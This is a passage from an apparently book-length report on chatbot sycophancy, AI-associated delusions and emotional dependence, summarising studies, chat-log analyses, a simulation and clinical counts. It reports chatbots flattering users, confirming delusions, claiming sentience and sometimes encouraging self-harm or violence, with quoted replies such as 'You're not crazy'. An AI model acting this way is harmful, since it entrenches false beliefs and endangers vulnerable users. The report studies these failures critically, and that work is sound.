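Readers noticed the flattery in about three days, which is somewhat reassuring, but it was blatant and arrived overnight, so anyone who had used ChatGPT the week before could see the difference. A more gradual change might have gone unnoticed for much longer. The user trial was also poorly suited to finding the problem, because it measured whether people liked the model, and a flattering model will tend to do well on that measure. The useful warning came from staff whose job was to judge the model's behavior, whether or not they enjoyed talking to it.

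### What flattery did to people's judgement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) measured how often chatbots side with their users and how this affects people. The researchers first gave 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Llama, thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of questionable conduct. On average, the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. One set of 2,000 posts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had voted that the poster was in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

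Three experiments with 2,405 Americans followed. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel of this kind and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot set up either to take their side or not to.

Those who got the flattering replies felt more strongly that they were in the right, by about 2.0 and 1.5 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined quarrels and 1.0 in the live chat. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. That difference ranged from half a point in the live chat to almost one and a half points in one of the imagined quarrels. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75%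 of those who had received disapproving ones. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Many described it as objective or fair. Training on approval feeds these judgements back into the model.

In one experiment, an AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. Participants who were told that an AI had written the replies trusted them less and rated them lower, but flattery changed their view of the quarrel about as much as it did for the others. Flattery was also not significantly more effective in a warm, human tone than in a neutral, machine-like one.

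The researchers compared approving replies only with disapproving ones. They had tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from disapproval making people more contrite rather than from flattery. The experiments also measured intentions after one conversation, not whether participants later apologised, and Reddit votes are an imperfect guide to who was right. Still, the effect appeared in ordinary adults discussing their own lives, and it acted on the reader directly, since feeling wrongly justified is a change in the reader's own beliefs. The sister who never gets an apology is harmed too, but only through what the reader does or fails to do.

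### Approval in real conversations

Mrinank Sharma, who led the 2023 study of sycophancy, also led *Who's in Charge?*, the disempowerment study described earlier. Sharma and colleagues used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One category, reality distortion potential, covers conversations that could lead the user to false beliefs. A case counts as severe if, for example, the chatbot confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information. Severe cases made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 severe cases a day.

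The risk varied widely by topic. The researchers flagged about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but under 1% of those about software development. These figures cover moderate and severe cases in which the conversation could distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. Software made up around 40% of all use, which kept the overall rate low. A person who asks what her boyfriend really thinks can't test the answer the way a programmer can by running the code.

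In cases where users' beliefs were at risk, the chatbot most often validated something the user already believed and seldom invented a new falsehood. In one group of severe cases, users described being watched or followed, and the chatbot treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof, using words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Users asked for such validation and built on it, and most of these conversations became more extreme.

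The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Flagged conversations received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did conversations in which the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message the chatbot had drafted, and these users often said they regretted it. This suggests that users give lower ratings once they have noticed a harm, but a user who has come to believe something false may be grateful. In a separate test on 360 artificial prompts, Anthropic's own preference model did not favour the risky replies much, but did not discourage them either.

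None of these figures is a catch rate, meaning the share of bad outputs that readers reject. The 0.076% is a share of all conversations, most of which contained nothing to catch, so it is closer to the rate of bad outputs, the *b* in the earlier formula. It also counts conversations by what they could do to a user, so someone who dismisses "CONFIRMED" counts the same as someone who believes it. In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that users had adopted false beliefs, but they could count only people who showed this in the chat, and they regard the figure as a likely minimum. Thumbs ratings do not give a catch rate either, because they come from the few people who click them and record whether someone was pleased. The 51% that Cheng and colleagues found on Reddit posts also measures what models write. Of the studies described here, only the one by Wen and colleagues measured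 how often readers rejected outputs known to be wrong.

### When agreement is right, and what else developers train on

Agreeing with the reader is often appropriate. A tenant who has correctly worked out that her landlord owes her a deposit should hear that she is right, and a grieving person rarely needs a counterargument. If raters favour agreement mainly in cases like these, their ratings are sound and the objection to training on approval is much weaker.

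*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), examined agreement in three large collections of human ratings, separating warranted agreement from agreement with claims that called for correction. The preferred reply and the alternative were usually equally agreeable. When they differed, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in two of the collections and 52% in the third. This preference was often strongest when the user was right.

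The preference for agreement did not disappear when the user was wrong, however, and it depended on who was rating. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare chatbots, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23 percentage points. Raters in a project designed to capture diverse values across five countries slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The findings are good evidence that people don't simply want flattery, but weaker evidence that training on their ratings is safe. The Meta researchers examined the ratings without training a model on them, and strong optimisation can turn a 59% preference into a much stronger one. A model may also learn from many cases of justified agreement that agreeing is rewarded in general.

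Developers also train models on more than ratings. Sharma and colleagues note that training now often includes artificial examples generated from a written statement of how the model should behave, though human feedback still plays a central part. The GPT-4o episode suggests that other signals can restrain sycophancy if they are given enough weight. In tests of 14 models released up to early 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found rates of unwarranted agreement from 0.18% to nearly 48%, so a usable chatbot evidently does not have to be sycophantic.

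A model trained with an AI judge instead of human raters can still become sycophantic, because someone has to tell the judge what to reward. The Meta team asked a language model to write marking schemes for appealing values such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The scheme for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Training a small model on 20 such schemes produced unwarranted agreement in 39.9% of test replies, compared with 36.9% when the schemes favoured the opposite values. The effect was modest, and the researchers had chosen these values because they were likely to produce it. With values picked at random, the effect went in both directions.

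Agreement can also increase after training. Many chatbots now keep notes about their users and add those notes to the conversation. When the researchers placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a question, unwarranted agreement rose in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average and by 21 in GPT-4o Mini. The profiles and questions were artificial, so these numbers do not measure how often this happens with real users.

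How users phrased their questions mattered even more. Without any profile, the models wrongly agreed 14% of the time with users who seemed open to disagreement and 34% with users who did not. So someone who has stopped wanting to hear objections, as the man at his desk may have by now, is likely to hear fewer of them.

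## Reinforcement of delusional beliefs

*Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a review, takes its definition of delusions from the American psychiatric manual DSM-5: "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Suppose a man thinks his colleagues are plotting against him, then learns that they were whispering about a surprise party for him. If he drops the belief, it was a mistaken suspicion, but if he concludes that the party was part of the plot, it is closer to a delusion.

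This definition is awkward to apply to chatbot users because a sycophantic chatbot tends not to supply conflicting evidence. Someone can hold a false belief for weeks before anybody finds out whether it is fixed. A *delusional spiral* is a long exchange in which a user's confidence in a false belief grows as the chatbot keeps confirming it. The belief may or may not become a delusion in the psychiatric sense.

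### Why clinicians dispute the label "AI psychosis"

Journalists usually call these cases "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that can include hallucinations and disorganised speech as well as delusions, but published accounts of chatbot users mostly concern their beliefs. The review *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) notes that nobody has established whether previously healthy users also develop the disordered thinking seen in schizophrenia. It instead uses "AI-associated delusions", a term that does not imply that one caused the other.

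People with psychosis have long worked books, films and new technology into their delusions, as Carlbring and Andersson (2025) point out in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, although the label "AI psychosis" suggests a new illness. A psychiatric paper of 1919 described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them, in one case through invisible wires attached to the bed. Augustin and colleagues accept this history but hypothesize that something has changed, because a chatbot can discuss a delusion with the patient and suggest what it means. A patient in 1950 could believe that the radio was sending him messages, but the radio could not discuss them with him.

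Another complaint is that the label "AI psychosis" covers several different things. Harvard's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) reports that John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, and two colleagues proposed sorting cases by the chatbot's role. A chatbot is an *amplifier* if it worsens existing symptoms and a *catalyst* if it sets off new ones. It is a *co-author* if it helps to write a harmful story over many exchanges, and merely the *object* if the delusion is about the chatbot, as when a patient believes that ChatGPT is spying on him. The difference between amplifier and catalyst matters most for judging the danger to people who were well before they used a chatbot.

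### A woman who wanted to reach her brother

Most of the well-known cases come from newspapers, but doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, published one backed by a medical record. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman who had never had psychosis or mania. She had worked on language models. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier.

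López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a woman who, after a stretch with very little sleep, began asking a chatbot whether her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself that she could talk to. The chatbot warned her at first that it could not replace him, but as she gave it more details about him, it began to treat the idea as possible. "You're not crazy," it told her. "You're at the edge of something." She came to believe that she was in contact with her brother. Doctors admitted her to hospital and treated her with antipsychotic drugs, and the delusion went away. She later stopped taking the drugs, went back to the chatbot and relapsed.

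A person who wonders whether she is losing touch with reality has a good reason to ask somebody else. The chatbot's reply, "You're not crazy," removed that reason, so it fed her belief and also made her less likely to check it with anyone. She was a target in the sense used earlier, because the harm was the belief itself.

The chatbot looks like a catalyst in this case, since the patient had no earlier psychosis. But lack of sleep can bring on psychosis without chatbot use, and Pierre and colleagues list it among the risk factors, along with drug use and a family history of psychosis. The relapse doesn't establish the chatbot's role either, because she had both stopped her medication and resumed the chats, and either could explain it.

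Augustin and colleagues propose that three chatbot behaviours combine to reinforce delusions. Chatbots pick up the user's vocabulary and style, which makes them feel familiar, they agree too readily, and they generate new material tailored to the user's history. In one case reported in the press, a man asked a chatbot to scan a receipt for Chinese food for hidden messages. The chatbot praised his eye and said the receipt contained references to his mother, a former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. A friend who only wanted to be agreeable would probably not have produced these connections. Chatbots also stay available for longer than a friend would. Another man, aged 47 and with no history of mental illness, spent more than 300 hours with a chatbot during his delusion. Augustin and colleagues stress that researchers have studied each of the three behaviours separately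 and have yet to show that they work together in this way.

### What 19 users' chat logs contained

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, obtained 4,761 conversations, containing 391,562 messages, of 19 people who had come to harm or whose families said they had. Some participants answered a public survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, which supports people whom chatbots have harmed emotionally. About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o, the model that received the flattering update of April 2025, and about 12% were with its successor, GPT-5.

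Nine of the logs involved invented science, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine involved the idea that the AI was sentient. Four users thought they had supernatural powers, and three felt that someone was watching them. One user began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe that it was a living version of one of the characters. Another tried to found a church. One user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

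To count behaviors across so many messages, the researchers read samples and defined 28 codes, each describing one behavior, with examples that fit and examples that didn't. Some codes applied to the user, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing isolation, and others to the chatbot, such as claiming to have feelings or dismissing counter-evidence. The researchers then used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to score from 0 to 10 how well each code fit each message, given the three messages before it. A score of at least 7 usually counted as a match, but the codes for self-harm and violence required at least 9.

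More than 70% of the chatbot's messages were sycophantic by one figure in the paper, and more than 80% by another. In 37.5% of its messages, the chatbot gave the user or the user's ideas grand significance. It told one person that an insight was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". It implied that it was sentient in 21.2% of messages. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and more than 45% of all messages, from users and the chatbot combined, showed some sign of delusion.

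The figures for grand significance and claims of sentience are more informative than the totals of 70% and 45%, which may include messages that are not sycophantic or delusional. One of the six codes for sycophancy is reflective summary, in which the chatbot restates what the user has said. This code matched 36.3% of the chatbot's messages, but counsellors also summarise in this way deliberately. The codes for delusional content include talk of AI consciousness and awakening, which many people discuss without being deluded.

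The researchers also labelled 560 messages themselves, and the language model's labels matched their majority view 77.9% of the time. Agreement varied a lot between codes and was close to chance for the one about a chatbot overstating its abilities. Two of the researchers read every message flagged for the most serious topics, and confirmed 69 in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm and 82 in which users expressed thoughts of violence. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in response to 56.4% of the suicide and self-harm messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in response to 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in 17% of cases according to the paper's text, but in a third according to one of its charts.

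After a message in which either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after a message without it. After a message in which the chatbot claimed to be sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer. Both comparisons account for how far into the conversation the message came. They don't show that such messages keep people talking, because a user who is already deeply involved will both stay longer and prompt more declarations of love. The chatbot was also 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest in the three messages after a user did.

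Moore and colleagues selected logs for harm and excluded those that showed no sign of delusion, so we can't tell from them how common spirals are or how a chatbot talks to someone who briefly considers an odd idea and then drops it. Without a comparison group, we also don't know whether more sycophancy goes with more delusion, since ordinary GPT-4o chats may have been nearly as sycophantic. The logs do show that chatbots confirmed delusions at great length in real conversations, and that they routinely agreed with users in those conversations.

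### A simulation of a rational user

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to test whether sycophancy causes delusional spirals, varying it while holding everything else constant. To test whether spirals require careless thinking, they made the simulated user an ideal reasoner, who updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes.

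The user is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In the simulation, vaccines are safe. Each round of the conversation has four steps.

1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her confidence. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so in 70% of rounds.
2. The bot privately draws two facts that bear on the question. Because vaccines are safe, each fact is reassuring with probability 3/5 and alarming with probability 2/5. If vaccines were dangerous, the probabilities would be the other way round.
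3. The bot replies. With probability π it is sycophantic and reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise it truthfully reports one of its two facts at random.
4. The user updates her belief, and the next round begins.

The bot is not told whether vaccines are safe and is not designed to convince her either way. She starts at 50% confidence, and the conversation lasts 100 rounds. If her confidence in the falsehood ever reaches 99%, the conversation counts as a catastrophic delusional spiral. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations for each value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. For comparison, they cite an estimate that leading chatbots are sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time.

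They then varied whether the bot was *factual* and whether the user was *informed*. A factual bot can choose which of its two facts to report but cannot invent any. An informed user knows that the bot may be flattering her and infers from its replies how often it does so, whereas an unsuspecting user assumes it is impartial.

| | Bot that can invent facts | Factual bot |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsuspecting user** | Spirals rise with π, from almost none to half of all conversations | Fewer spirals, but they still rise with π, detectably from π = 0.1 |
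| **Informed user** | Far fewer spirals; above the impartial bot's rate for π from 0.1 to 0.5, then declining | Fewer than for the unsuspecting user; they rise with π, detectably from π = 0.2 |

The researchers also tried a bot that made up claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion. Unsuspecting users fell into spirals with that bot too, but less often than with the flattering bot at every value of π above zero, so invented facts alone don't fully explain the spirals. The flattering bot adds a loop in which the user's opinion shapes the reply, and the reply shapes the opinion she voices next. Dohnány and colleagues describe the same loop and produced a version of it by having one language model play both user and chatbot.

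The informed user detects a bot that lies constantly, because its claims always match what she has just said. A factual bot is harder to detect, and it did more harm to an informed user than a bot that could lie.

### How true facts can lead to a false belief

The parameters allow us to follow a user by hand. Suppose she is unsuspecting and the bot always flatters her (π = 1) but states only true facts. An alarming fact, such as a child's severe allergic reaction after a flu jab, is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe. So each alarming fact multiplies her odds on the falsehood by 1.5, and each reassuring one divides them by 1.5. When she has seen *n* more alarming facts than reassuring ones, her odds are

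1.5ⁿ to 1.

With a surplus of 11, the odds are about 86 to 1, or 98.9%. With 12 they are about 130 to 1, or 99.2%, and she has crossed the threshold.

How often she sees an alarming fact depends on what she says. If she says that vaccines are dangerous, the bot shows her one whenever at least one of its two facts is alarming, which happens in 1 − 0.6² = 64% of rounds. If she says that they are safe, it shows her an alarming fact only when both are alarming, in 0.4² = 16% of rounds. When her confidence in the falsehood is *q*, the chance of an alarming fact is therefore

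0.64*q* + 0.16(1 − *q*) = 0.16 + 0.48*q*.

At the start, when *q* is 0.5, this chance is 40%, the same as with an impartial bot, so most users drift towards the truth. But the chance rises with her confidence in the falsehood and passes 50% when *q* reaches 0.34 / 0.48, or about 71%. Above that point she sees more alarming facts than reassuring ones, and her belief drifts towards the falsehood. Seeing just three more alarming facts than reassuring ones takes her from 50% to 77%. When she is 90% sure, the bot confirms the falsehood in 59% of rounds.

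By the same arithmetic, she would have about a 15% chance of eventually passing 99% if the conversation could go on forever. With an impartial bot, the chance would be (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%.

Everything the bot told her was true, but her belief went wrong because of the facts she never saw. Looking up every statement would have turned up no errors, so a catch rate can't measure this failure. This limits the reader safeguard, because the nurse's method of checking a reply against a reference book works on one statement at a time.

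Someone who starts out only 1% sure that vaccines are dangerous will almost always say that they are safe, so the flattering bot shows alarming facts in about 16% of rounds, fewer than an impartial bot would, and pushes her further towards the truth. In this simulation, then, a flattering but truthful bot is much more likely to strengthen an existing suspicion than to create a new one.

How strongly a person reacts to each piece of evidence also matters. Dohnány and colleagues note that people with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, which psychologists call jumping to conclusions. Suppose a user treats each fact as twice as strong as it is, so that it multiplies or divides her odds by 3. A single alarming fact then takes her from 50% to 75%, past the tipping point, and a surplus of five alarming facts over reassuring ones takes her past 99%.

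### How much the simulation proves

The title's claim about "ideal Bayesians" describes the unsuspecting user a little too favorably, since she reasons perfectly but from the false assumption that the bot is impartial. The informed user doesn't make that assumption, and probability theory limits how often she can go badly wrong. If she starts at even odds and correctly understands everything about how the bot works except how often it flatters, she will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99. This limit is an average over the rates of flattery she considers possible. For unsuspecting users, the figure can be one in two. Most of the damage in the simulation therefore comes from not knowing about sycophancy.

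Chandra and colleagues agree that informing users helps, but point out that even small increases in risk matter when a product has a billion users. They also have reason to doubt that real people would do as well as the informed user. Eugene Torres, one of their examples, was an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe. On a chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. He eventually suspected that the chatbot was flattering him, but his spiral continued. In studies they cite, some people who noticed the flattery became more sceptical, while others thought it was fine.

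The simulated user also lacks most of what protects people from delusion, such as friends and newspapers, and much of what puts them at risk, such as poor sleep or a wish for the falsehood to be true. The user starts out 50% confident in the falsehood, which is plausible for a worried parent reading about vaccines but hardly for someone wondering whether they live in a false universe. The simulation shows that sycophancy is enough to produce spirals in a simple setting, even with a factual bot, but it can't be used to estimate how many real spirals began that way.

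### How often it happens

The Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases by late 2025, and journalists had linked at least 14 deaths to serious cases. These are counts of reports, and nobody knows how many people used chatbots as heavily without harm. After reading about AI psychosis in the news, Torous expected a wave of patients in his clinic, but it never came.

The best clinical count comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Bergson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, searched its medical records from December 2022 to April 2026 for words such as "ChatGPT" and found 73 patients whose main diagnosis included psychosis. Three raters read the notes and judged that chatbot use had worsened psychosis in 28 patients and had been neutral in 17. The other 28 had delusions about AI,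 but their records did not show that they had used a chatbot.

The hospital had treated 215,712 people for mental health problems in that time, so the 28 make up about one in 7,700, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The chatbot was an amplifier in 18 of the 28 cases and the object of the delusion in six. It was a catalyst in three, according to Lee's *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (2026), a Korean article on the study. One patient fitted none of the categories. The raters did not class any chatbot as a co-author, according to Liu's *与AI互动或加重初发精神病患者症状* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report. That is surprising because chatbots constantly elaborated on delusions in the chat logs. One reason may be that a doctor would write down that a patient believed ChatGPT had confirmed his mission, but not who thought of the mission first.

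The 0.013% figure does not measure the risk to chatbot users, because the 215,712 patients include people who never used a chatbot. It also does not measure the risk to people with psychosis, because most of the patients presumably came for other problems. Among the 45 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned chatbot use, 62% got worse. But this surely far overstates the risk to chatbot users with psychosis, because doctors are much more likely to record a patient's chatbot use if it seems to have caused trouble.

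The study probably missed many cases, because its search could find only patients whose clinicians asked or happened to hear about chatbot use and wrote it down. It also missed people who never sought treatment and those whose false beliefs fell short of psychosis. Someone who spends a month and his savings on an imaginary mathematical breakthrough might never appear in a psychiatric record. The study may also have overcounted, because the raters had to judge from notes whether a chatbot had made things worse, using a rating system that nobody had validated clinically. All the patients came from one hospital.

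In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that 0.07% of ChatGPT users active in a given week showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. OpenAI described such conversations as rare and hard to detect. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, cautions that the estimate comes from the company's own automated analysis.

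The 560,000 people showed signs of illness while using ChatGPT, but it may not have made them ill. Schizophrenia alone affects about one person in 300 worldwide, according to the World Health Organization, which would be more than two and a half million people in a random group of 800 million. A service of that size would have many users with psychosis even if it had never harmed anyone. The estimate does show how many vulnerable people a sycophantic chatbot could affect. If it made matters worse for one in a hundred of them, that would be 5,600 people.

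### Which came first

Of the 28 Vanderbilt patients whom chatbots seemed to have made worse, 17 (61%) were in their first episode of psychosis. The share was 29% among those with delusions about AI but no recorded use, and Lee gives 17.6% (three of 17) for the neutral users. Only three of the 28 were catalyst cases, meaning the raters thought the chatbot had started the psychosis. They did not think so for at least 14 of the 17 first-episode patients, so the high share doesn't show that chatbots are giving psychosis to healthy people.

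Psychosis often develops gradually, and a person may feel for months that something is odd before seeing a doctor. Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, told Psychiatric News that such people are "hungry for answers" about what they are starting to experience. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that many of them turned to search engines before chatbots existed. The illness may therefore lead to the heavy chatbot use. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, an article on possible mechanisms, considers it equally plausible that existing vulnerability draws people into intensive use, which then makes the condition worse. The cause of sleeplessness is just as unclear, because all-night conversations can deprive someone of sleep, but a person who is becoming manic may already be awake at night and looking for someone to talk to.

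Reverse causation of this kind would not rule out harm from the chatbot. If a frightened person asks whether the neighbours are sending signals and the chatbot says yes, the answer can worsen an illness that the chatbot did not start. A sensible answer may also do the most good while someone is still looking for explanations. Patients who have lived with psychosis for years often have a doctor, medication and some practice at doubting their own conclusions, which might explain why fewer of them were among those harmed.

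The timing of the cases is weaker evidence that GPT-4o contributed to them than it looks. Of the 28 cases, 24 came to the hospital's attention after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers note that this model was known for sycophancy. But the period after the release covered about 23 of the 40 months, so about 16 cases would have fallen in it at a steady rate. Growing chatbot use would have raised that rate. ChatGPT's weekly users nearly doubled between April 2025 and February 2026 alone. Clinicians were also more likely to ask about AI psychosis once newspapers began to write about it. Growth in use and awareness could account for the remaining difference even if the chatbot's behavior had not changed.

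Augustin and colleagues conclude that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion, which seems right for any individual patient. The case that chatbots amplify delusions is still fairly good, because several kinds of evidence with different weaknesses support it. The chat logs show chatbots confirming delusions, the simulation shows how confirmation can entrench a belief, and clinicians who read patients' notes most often judged that the chatbot had worsened an existing problem. There is much less evidence that chatbots act as catalysts, chiefly three patients at Vanderbilt and a few individual reports, such as that of the woman in San Francisco.

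### What OpenAI reported improving

The October 2025 report also described an update that OpenAI had made, with help from mental health clinicians, to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI estimated that the update led to 65% fewer replies that fell short of its standards in real conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems. On an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the updated model met the standards 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version of GPT-5. Clinicians who compared replies to difficult conversations found 39% fewer undesirable replies from the updated model than from GPT-4o.

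The clinicians' figure is the smallest of the three, although they compared the update with an older model. An outside study, JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, tested three versions of ChatGPT with prompts of the kind a person with psychosis might write. GPT-5 did better than the free product that most people use, but all three versions often gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies. Moore and colleagues also found sycophancy and delusional content in their participants' GPT-5 chats, but they had too few of these chats to say whether GPT-5 was better or worse than GPT-4o.

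These tests all score the chatbot's replies, and none tracked whether users' beliefs changed. A reply that meets a written standard may still do little to help someone who has spent 300 hours in the same conversation.

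## Emotional dependence on chatbots

Talking to a chatbot could harm a person without leading them to believe anything false. For example, a widower who spends 300 hours talking to a companion chatbot and types good night to it could end up worse off if the conversations replace something else in his life.

### What counts as dependence

*Emotional dependence* means continuing to seek a chatbot's company despite harm to the user's wellbeing or other relationships. Heavy use alone doesn't qualify. A translator who keeps a chatbot open for eight hours a day would be annoyed to lose it, but she wouldn't miss its company. Taking comfort from a chatbot isn't enough either. Someone who complains to one after a bad day at work, feels better and then rings her sister hasn't harmed her wellbeing or her relationships.

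Attachment is a closer description of emotional dependence on chatbots. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, lists the four signs psychologists look for: people want to stay close to whoever they are attached to, suffer when separated, turn to them for comfort, and draw enough security from them to get on with the rest of life. He argues that users of companion apps show all four, but considers the evidence for the last one tentative. People in good marriages show the same signs, so attachment is not a disorder.

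Other measures come from research on addiction. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) define salience (the activity dominates a person's thinking and behaviour), tolerance (it takes more of the activity to get the same effect) and withdrawal (stopping feels bad). A keen marathon runner might have all three, so to call an attachment dependence, we also need evidence that it is making the person's life worse.

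That can happen without a single bad message. Suppose the widower spends 40 minutes a night with the app, or about 243 hours a year, and every message is kind and none is false. He may well have gained if he would otherwise have watched television. But if he would have gone to choir practice, and the choir has stopped asking after him, he has lost something important, though no particular message caused the loss. The earlier formula for harm gives zero here because none of the messages is a bad output.

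### Liking, wanting and a dial for warmth

Psychologists distinguish *liking*, the pleasure an experience gives, from *wanting*, the drive to seek it again. The two usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. A smoker may get little pleasure from the twentieth cigarette of the day and still go out in the rain to smoke it.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether warm chatbots have this effect. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers trained another list, *v*, that makes the model's replies warmer when added to its activations, *h*, and they controlled the dose with a multiplier:

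new activations = *h* + λ*v*.

The researchers made five versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, using a setting called λ to vary its warmth. With λ at +1, the model joked, expressed emotions, claimed experiences of its own and acted invested in the user. At 0 it behaved as usual, and at −1 it was cold and formal. A test with 297 people confirmed that the replies seemed steadily warmer as λ rose and stayed about as coherent.

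Two trials followed, with 3,534 British adults in all. In one, 2,028 people talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later. Within each trial, the researchers randomly assigned the model's warmth and whether people discussed personal matters or British politics. They also varied whether the model could see earlier chats, which mostly made no difference. They did not randomly assign people between the trials, so comparisons between the two are weaker than comparisons within each.

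The table compares the warm versions (λ above zero) with the cold ones (λ below zero) in the four-week trial. All scales run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Average lead of warm over cold | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.4 points | Lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | No clear difference | Stable |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points | Rose for everyone, slightly faster with warm versions |
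| Feeling understood by it | 10.3 points | Fell for everyone, faster with warm versions |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 points | Compared at the end only |

The warm versions' lead in engagement shrank by 62% because their ratings fell by 0.17 points a session, or about three points in all, while ratings of the cold versions rose by slightly more.

Wanting, by contrast, increased. Sadness at the end of conversations, which the researchers call separation distress, rose by almost two points a week on average. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. The odds of doing so were about twice as high as after a single conversation.

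Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a warmth of about λ = 0.5, and the warmest version put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that they were getting warmer. The typical 2025 model corresponded to a λ of about 0.28, so a somewhat warmer one would be near the peak. Training on approval could make models warmer, because raters usually judge a single conversation, and warmth has its biggest advantage in the first one.

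After a month, the estimated difference in emotional health between people who had talked to warm versions and those who had talked to cold ones was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of 0.05 either way, so the study would probably have detected even a small average effect. People assigned to personal topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to politics. Comparison with the single-conversation trial suggests that this was because talking about politics helped people somewhat, while talking about personal topics had no effect.

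Over the month, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of dependence. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one extra person showed this pattern. When the chatbot was warm and the topics were personal, it was one in 11. One in 23 is only about four percentage points, so most of the people who showed the pattern would probably have shown it with a cold chatbot too. The researchers also put every participant into one of four groups, so a small change counted as much as a large one.

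The trial therefore shows that chatbots made people want to use them more without measurably improving their lives. Average wellbeing did not fall, so the trial does not show dependence as defined above. However, an average can hide serious harm to a few people, and participants used the chatbots for ten minutes a day, far less than the heaviest users do.

### Hours spent and habits kept

The best-known evidence on heavy use comes from *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a trial by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned them to text or one of two voice modes, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

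People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, socialized less and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use, even after adjusting for their earlier scores. But participants chose how long to talk, and their daily averages ranged from about one minute to 28. Someone having a bad month may both use ChatGPT more and feel lonelier, and the random assignment doesn't rule this out. The associations were also small. Loneliness at the start of the study predicted loneliness at the end much better than chatbot use did.

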